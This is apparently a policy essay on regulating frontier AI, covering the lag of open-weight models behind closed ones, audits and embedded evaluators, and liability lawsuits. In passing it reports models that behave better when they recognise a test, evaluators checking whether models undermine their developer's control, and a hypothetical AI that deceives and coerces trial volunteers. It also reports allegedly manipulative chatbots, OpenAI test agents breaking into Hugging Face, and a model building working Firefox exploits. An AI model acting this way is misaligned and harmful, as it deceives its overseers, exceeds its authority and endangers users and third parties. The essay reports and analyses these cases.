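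These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A likely explanation is that developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer still.

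Neither side of the 2023 argument predicted the gap between open and closed models very well. Sernau expected free models to overtake closed ones unless the companies changed course, but free models are still behind. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing might work for a few years, but a closed developer's lead over the best open-weight model is now only months.

### What a few months can buy

Suppose a law makes the leading developers test each new model for D months before releasing it, and an equally capable open-weight model, which the law does not cover, appears L months after the closed one would otherwise have come out. The closed model, with its safeguards, is then the only one available to the public for L − D months. If L is three to seven months, two months of testing leaves one to five months. With ten months of testing, about the median FDA review time for a standard new drug,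 the open model, without those safeguards, would come out three to seven months before the closed one.

That is somewhat too pessimistic. Open-weight developers can learn from closed models, as Vicuna's developers did from ChatGPT, so delaying the leaders may also slow their followers. Still, a long review that covers only the leaders could easily make things worse.

The time is more useful if defenders get the model before the public does. Anthropic tried this voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected organisations that protect important software. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider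 comparable, was released at the end of August, so the head start lasted a little under five months.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models made it largely pointless to restrict one company's model. That was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American models, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Z.ai had a better objection to the restricted release. Baptista and Chen reported its view that open-source developers and small security teams also needed these tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. This is Howard's argument about power, and a government running such a scheme would have to decide who gets access.

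Users remain exposed to a software vulnerability until someone writes a fix and they install it. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public in its code but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A few months is enough to fix a lot of software if companies deliver updates quickly, but it is probably not enough to secure the world's DNA printers.

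It is still unclear how much harm the open release did. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. After a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, which some called "Black October", he largely stood by that view, but nervously, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The surge does not settle the matter, because disclosures also rise when defenders find and report more flaws.

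A government that wants more than a few months must apply the same rule to open-weight developers. The United States could do that with Amazon. It could also ban Chinese open-weight models at home, but criminals and people abroad would keep their copies. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Delaying the next release from Moonshot or Z.ai would require cooperation from those companies or the Chinese government.

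## Audits: who would check the companies, and with what access

Delaying a model's release helps only if someone competent examines the model in the meantime. In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter, Sam Altman and many of his critics all called for outside audits, but the audits they had in mind ranged from a review by a consultant the company hired to an inspection by someone with legal powers.

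### What an audit needs

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied audits in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields for lessons for AI. Their findings, slightly regrouped, are that audits need a standard, access, independence, publication and a consequence.

Without a standard, the company can decide what counts as passing. Organic farm inspectors apply a federal standard, whereas Facebook's privacy assessors judged the company against statements its own managers had written. Every audit system in the survey gave auditors some way to see confidential records or enter the premises, but outsiders studying AI products usually had no such access.

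An auditor's independence depends largely on who picks the auditor and who pays. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to falsely report that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

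Publishing an audit lets other people judge both the company and the auditor, and it protects against selective quotation. Raji and colleagues recount that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as 100% accurate under a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing lawsuits over how it had collected its photographs. Someone also has to be able to act on a bad result, or the company can ignore it.

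Some of the most influential checks on AI came from people with no special access. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex. The programs' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The US government's standards institute, NIST, had been testing facial recognition for years without comparing racial groups. When it compared them in 2019, as Raji and colleagues recount, it found that programs could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Research of this kind led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product redesigns.

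Buolamwini and Gebru could do their study because the programs were on sale. People outside a company can't test its models this way before release, or find out whether its staff ignored a warning during training.

### The government asks for advice

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how audits, assessments and certification could make AI companies accountable. It also asked who should do the checking, what they should have access to and whether the law should require any of these checks. More than 1,400 comments arrived by June. Most came from individuals, and industry sent roughly half of the comments from organisations.

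The AI companies accepted outside testing in principle but disagreed about the government's role. OpenAI described the outside experts it had hired to attack its models before release, and repeated its support for licensing more capable models in future. Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, with NIST coordinating them, and opposed a single new regulator. Anthropic told the NTIA that no robust and comprehensive process yet existed for evaluating advanced AI. It asked the government to spend more on evaluation research and to require companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results.

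Anthropic's answer complicated the case for introducing compulsory audits soon, since even an inspector with full access would have had few reliable tests to run. Other commenters were more worried about enforcement. Twenty-three state attorneys general asked that any federal law let the states enforce it too, as they already do with much consumer law.

The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024, recommended that federal agencies require independent audits or evaluations of high-risk AI and leave them voluntary for other AI. To make this possible, the government would help develop standards for audits and qualifications for auditors, and would pay for research and testing facilities. Companies would disclose more about their models in a standard form, somewhat like a nutrition label. The report also proposed a national register of high-risk AI systems and a database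 of incidents.

The consultation thus moved the official position beyond self-regulation, at least for risky uses. But the NTIA could only make recommendations, so it could not force a company to give auditors access.

### Two ways to organise the auditors

Raji and colleagues thought policy had focused too much on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. Google had dismissed researchers who criticised large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed internal warnings about bias and misinformation. In August 2021 Facebook also disabled the accounts of outside researchers, from New York University, who were studying political advertising on the site. It said their software broke its rules on collecting data.

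They therefore wanted the law to give qualified outsiders access and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits. They also wanted auditors to be accredited, so that access would not depend on the company's opinion of them. They warned against limiting these rights to too few people. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, gives academic researchers a right to request data from platforms, but journalists and campaigners had done much of the important work on algorithms.

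Giving more outsiders access also makes it more likely that secrets will leak. This risk was manageable for hiring software and advertising systems, the usual subjects of audits in 2022. It is more serious for a frontier model, because anyone who copies the parameters has the model. Accreditation would help, but the law would probably need to give a small group of outsiders deep access and a larger group much more limited access.

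Government inspectors are the obvious alternative to private auditors, but there were too few of them. A 2022 bill in Congress would have added 75 staff to the Federal Trade Commission for this kind of work. Public inspectors are not always thorough, either. Raji and colleagues note that when the Food and Drug Administration assessed medical AI, it relied largely on manufacturers' own tests, which used limited and old data.

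Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed creating a market in regulation. They first published the idea in 2019, revised it in April 2023 and developed it further in a journal article, Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry has the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their system would divide the work in four steps:

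1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments or an acceptably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private firms apply for licences to act as regulators, and must show that their methods can achieve that result.
3. Every company in the regulated industry has to buy the services of one of these licensed regulators.
4. The government audits the regulators and checks the results.

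A private regulator for banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests the bank's AI. Private regulators would compete for customers, so each would have a reason to find better and cheaper methods. One regulator could also serve companies in several countries if each government licensed it.

The danger, as with TRUSTe's website seals, is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this. It would revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers kept missing the target, so a lenient regulator would risk losing its business.

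That defence is reasonable for payment fraud, which happens often enough to measure. It is much weaker for the rare disasters that motivated the licensing proposals. If a lenient regulator lets a company release a model that has a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic, probably nothing will happen that year, and the regulator's record will look as good as a strict competitor's. The government would have to judge the regulator's tests instead of waiting for results, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to supply.

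### Could audits replace firmer rules?

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, thought the enthusiasm for audits was a problem. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), published the same month as the NTIA's call for comments, it argued that audits usually address narrow technical questions. An auditor can check whether software that claims to read job applicants' emotions works equally well for men and women, but the audit doesn't cover whether employers should use such software at all. A good score also makes the product easier to sell.

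AI Now also objected that audits leave much of the work of finding harm to outsiders, who have far less money and information than the companies. The big technology companies also help define what an audit is and sell auditing tools. AI Now wanted companies to have to prove that their products were not harmful, and lawmakers to ban some uses outright. It feared that lawmakers would require audits, consider the matter settled and never pass the bans.

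Raji and colleagues agree with much of this. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable, and saw a risk of rubber-stamping like that in corporate social responsibility reports. But they also describe a case in which an audit helped to bring about firmer rules. After outsiders measured the errors of facial recognition, several companies suspended sales and legislators took up the issue. A ban also needs someone to detect violations, and a requirement that companies prove their products safe needs someone competent to check the proof.

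The disagreement is partly about what kind of audit lawmakers will require. Outside auditors with legal access who can study whatever they find suspicious may well strengthen the case for a ban. A contractor's yearly certificate covering one or two statistics is more likely to replace a ban.

### New York City tries it

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, one of the first laws to require audits of AI, on 5 July 2023. The law applies to software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

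The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although an applicant might use that figure in a discrimination lawsuit. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks good employees.

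Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied compliance in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports for 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and 13 notices.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly, and employers judge for themselves whether their software qualifies. An employer can say that its recruiters give the score no more weight than anything else, and outsiders cannot easily check. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that an employer had no such tool, had decided its tool was exempt, or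 was ignoring the law.

The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the enforcing city agency had received two complaints in the law's first two years. This is unsurprising, because an applicant who never sees a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, but they don't deter companies if the agency does not look for violations.

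New York's law created a clear formula, a requirement that auditors have no financial interest in the tool's maker or the employer, and a duty to publish. But nobody could look inside a company to see whether the law applied. This experience fits AI Now's prediction about narrow audits well. Still, a stronger law could require every large employer to declare what software it uses, and the city could check some of the answers.

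### Evaluators move into the laboratories

New York was auditing finished products, but by 2026 the evaluators of frontier models had concluded that this was too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research earns its income from evaluating AI and so benefits if companies accept this argument, but incidents in the summer of 2026, some of them during training and testing, strongly supported the argument.

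In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic went first, announcing such access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026).

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with its competitors, but may share it when it is relevant to a risk. The six work separately from the rest of METR for the same reason.

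Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR can then say publicly what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of its three levels, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish.

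On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a limited assignment. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined.

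Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make training safer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The non-profit laboratory Transluce published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can read the models' raw reasoning and the records of earlier tests. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

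| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk team | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Payment | None for its first large assessment, apart from free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides, within agreed categories | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
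| Limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. If Transluce wants to see more than the agreement covers, OpenAI decides whether to allow it, and Transluce will report what it asked for and whether it got it. Disputes can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the unredacted report. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation under assessment.

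### Do the new arrangements meet the five needs?

These audits are strongest on access. METR's team can watch models in training and see whether safeguards work in practice, which no outsider could do in 2023. OpenAI's assessors see much less. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

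There is still no agreed standard for audits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing at all (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and publish their evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims that evaluators can then test, as Apollo's own work at OpenAI tries to do. The two approaches are compatible but will take time, and until then two good evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model.

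**Independence** is harder to judge. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first large assessment. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly, and 春夏冬 reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in their joint field over five years. Anthropic would prefer that a pooled fund or the government pay evaluators, but neither source of funding exists yet. Gujarat's factories also paid their auditors directly before the experiment, though Accenture is big enough not to depend on one client.

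Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with comparable friendships would often have to withdraw from an audit. But the field is so small that it would be difficult to find people who understand frontier models and know nobody who builds them.

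METR's published work is some evidence against the suspicion that it is lenient with its friends. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and agreed with it only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In October METR reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports and judged that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and that the safeguards deserved little credit. Anthropic had the right to block that review but did not.

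Anthropic has already restricted the **publication** of one outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader power than its October announcement describes. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

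METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had to leave out, so readers know that something is missing. But they cannot tell whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. In late November Liam Byrne, the chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing evidence, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up the race that worries METR. A regulator or a parliamentary committee could read such material in confidence, but Anthropic turned that down too.

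The only consequence METR can impose on Anthropic is embarrassment. It cannot fine the company or stop it from training a model, and Gyges stresses that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority. The bank did not invite them and cannot remove them, and if they find something dangerous, the authority can order the bank to change it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

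## Liability: making developers pay for the harm they cause

A court can make an AI company pay damages, while an evaluator such as METR can only embarrass it. Liability doesn't require a licensing agency or an agreed safety test before release, so it appealed in 2023 to people who distrusted both regulators and companies.

### Three ways to sue over one bad answer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together. It wrongly tells him that he can, and he ends up in hospital. He could sue the developer on three grounds.

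For negligence, he has to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and injured him as a result. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If checking answers against a drug database costs $1 million and removes a 50% chance of $4 million in harm from injuries, the developer should have paid for the check.

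Under product liability, the man has to show that the chatbot was defective, for example because a safer design was practical or because it lacked a proper warning. The developer can then be liable even if its engineers were careful. Product liability still resembles negligence, because courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one.

Under strict liability in its purest form, a developer must pay for an injury its chatbot causes, even if the developer was careful and the chatbot had no defect. American courts mostly reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

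### Who wrote the answer?

The man would probably lose on any of these grounds if Section 230 covered what chatbots write. The law protects a service from liability only for content that others supply, and a service responsible even "in part" for creating the content loses that protection. In 2023 lawyers disagreed about whether a company loses it when its model composes the text.

Most of the prominent people who addressed the question in 2023 thought generative AI fell outside Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. At a Supreme Court hearing in February, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry does more than select other people's content. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, said it did not protect generative AI. Sam Altman told senators in May that it was not the right framework.

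Jess Miers, a lawyer then at Chamber of Progress, argued that Section 230 should apply because a model responds to a user's prompt and draws on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine takes extracts from websites. She also argued that small developers might not survive the lawsuits without protection. Her comparison fits a chatbot that summarises an article containing a false statement, but it is weaker in the case of the man with the two medicines if no user or website supplied the advice he received.

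Hawley and Blumenthal tried to settle the question in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230's protection from any claim involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. The wording was so broad that a social network might have lost its protection for a user's defamatory post because an AI tool had corrected the grammar. In December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired with that Congress.

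The two senators' framework of September 2023, which proposed licences as well, repeated the exclusion. It would also have let people sue when AI systems invaded their privacy, violated their civil rights or otherwise harmed them, without waiting for the new oversight body to act.

AI companies have since made surprisingly little use of Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023 after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of him embezzling money from a gun rights group. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in its defense, but it still won in May 2025. The judge pointed out that OpenAI warned users about errors, that the journalist had not believed the story and that Walters had not shown any harm.

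### What liability can do, and three limits

A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Officials don't have to know which precautions are best, because the company's engineers, who usually know the product better than anyone, look for them. Liability therefore uses the expertise that supporters of self-regulation rightly valued, without depending on the company's goodwill.

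The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when companies know more about a risk than regulators do. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the full harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI has features that favor each approach, because developers know the most about their models but could cause more harm than they can pay for.

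Developers could also escape lawsuits because it is hard to prove that a model caused the harm. The man may have misread a label, or taken the medicines before he read the answer. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the developer can reply that a search engine would have been enough. The developer also holds most of the records that could show otherwise.

Responsibility is often spread among several companies. If one trains the model, another builds it into a health app, and a clinic offers the app to patients, each can blame the others. With an open-weight model, the person who removed the safeguards may be impossible to find or have no money, and the original developer may be in a country whose courts will not enforce a judgment against it.

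The third limit is that the harm may be larger than the company. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

Expected harm = 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

Expected liability = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The developer's expected bill is lower than the $1 billion in expected harm because the developer would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, leaving the victims to bear the other $900 billion. Suppose a $500 million safeguard would remove the risk completely. Society would avoid $1 billion in expected harm for half that amount. But the developer would be spending $500 million to avoid an expected bill of $100 million, so its shareholders are better off without the safeguard. Strict liability doesn't help, because the developer still couldn't pay more than $100 billion.

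### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wanted strict liability for harm from the distinctive dangers of advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim.

Insurance would make the developer pay for the risk in advance. If the imaginary developer had to insure the full $1 trillion, an insurer with perfect information would charge about $1 billion, before adding its own costs and profit. With the safeguard in place, the premium would fall to almost nothing, so the developer would save money by installing it. Weil proposes that the required coverage increase with the model's dangerous capabilities.

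But no insurer could pay out $1 trillion. The insurance broker Aon put the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. In late 2025 several American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

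Weil proposes using punitive damages to cover the risks that insurance cannot. Courts would impose them after small accidents that could easily have been much worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. The patients' injuries are limited, but the developer has evidently released a system that will harm people to reach its goal. The court would make the developer pay for the disaster it risked as well as the injuries it caused.

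The imaginary developer gives an idea of the sums involved. Its expected liability is $900 million too low. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident, and the safeguard would prevent that too. To make up the shortfall, the punitive damages for the small accident would have to be

$900 million ÷ 0.1 = $9 billion

The developer can afford $9 billion, so the threat is credible, and the $500 million safeguard now looks cheap. But the award is 900 times the compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness, so Weil's version would probably need new legislation and would face a constitutional challenge even then.

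The method works only if a small accident with the same cause as the large one happens first. If a model behaves well until it does something catastrophic, there is no earlier accident to sue over. Juries would also have to set damages for a disaster that did not happen, and experts' estimates of its probability could differ by a factor of a thousand.

Economists might also object that developers don't receive all the benefits of their inventions, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful work. Governments can subsidise that work, which seems better than leaving victims uncompensated. Setting the damages is a more serious problem. Weil's proposal reduces the regulator's need to know which safeguard works, but a court still has to know roughly how dangerous the model was.

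### Europe drops one liability law and keeps another

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 was meant to make causation easier to prove. If a victim showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably affected what the AI system did, the court would have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's output unless the company proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

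The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that it duplicated other laws. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the text, objected that companies and victims would now face rules that differed from country to country.

The industry groups' argument had some merit, because the EU had revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new version treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It also lets courts order disclosure of evidence, and presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

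But the two directives covered different harms. Under the revised one, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The withdrawn directive would have helped a job applicant rejected by a biased program, but the revised one does not.

### Lawsuits over what chatbots told people

American courts are working out the answers case by case. These are the main lawsuits over physical harm and break-ins:

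| Lawsuit | Legal theory | Remedy sought | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, October 2024 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Damages | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI, August 2025, and 32 related suits | Mostly product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Damages, changes to ChatGPT | Before one judge in San Francisco |
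| Florida v. OpenAI, June 2026 | Negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Damages, penalties, court orders | Pending |
| LASST v. OpenAI, September 2026 | Unfair competition, based on a computer crime law | Court order only | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI, November 2026 | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Court order, surrender of profits, penalties | Pending |

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing that they had designed the service to seem human and draw children in. The defendants replied that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

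In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also kept Google in the case, even though another company had released the app, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component of it. The defendants then agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms, before a jury had heard the evidence or an appeal court had reviewed the ruling.

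The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 after his suicide that April. *Litigation Case Study*, published by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, sets out the parents' argument that ChatGPT's design was defective. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, and that it kept the conversations going while the self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. The flags matter for negligence because they suggest that OpenAI had the means to notice that he was at risk. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that it had not caused his death.

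Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A San Francisco judge then ordered the California cases to be coordinated so that the families could share evidence and argue common legal questions once. There were 13 of these cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

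*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. Their central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case strict product liability would not apply. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, not just that ChatGPT was badly designed. Europe's revised directive avoids this dispute by defining software as a product.

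It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused harm when the victim never used it. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits, one for each estate. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop that case in federal court.

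OpenAI is making a similar attempt in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling on that argument would matter well beyond this case, because the licensing proposals of 2023 were largely about people who might use a model to kill strangers, and families suing over such killings would have to overcome the same defence.

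State governments can sue without finding an injured customer willing to go to court. Florida's attorney general brought ten claims against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office wants Altman to be personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. Altman could not pay for a catastrophe, but a chief executive may care more about a safeguard when his own money is at stake, not just the shareholders'. In September, Florida also asked for an emergency order to halt the development of OpenAI's models, as Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*.

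### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September.

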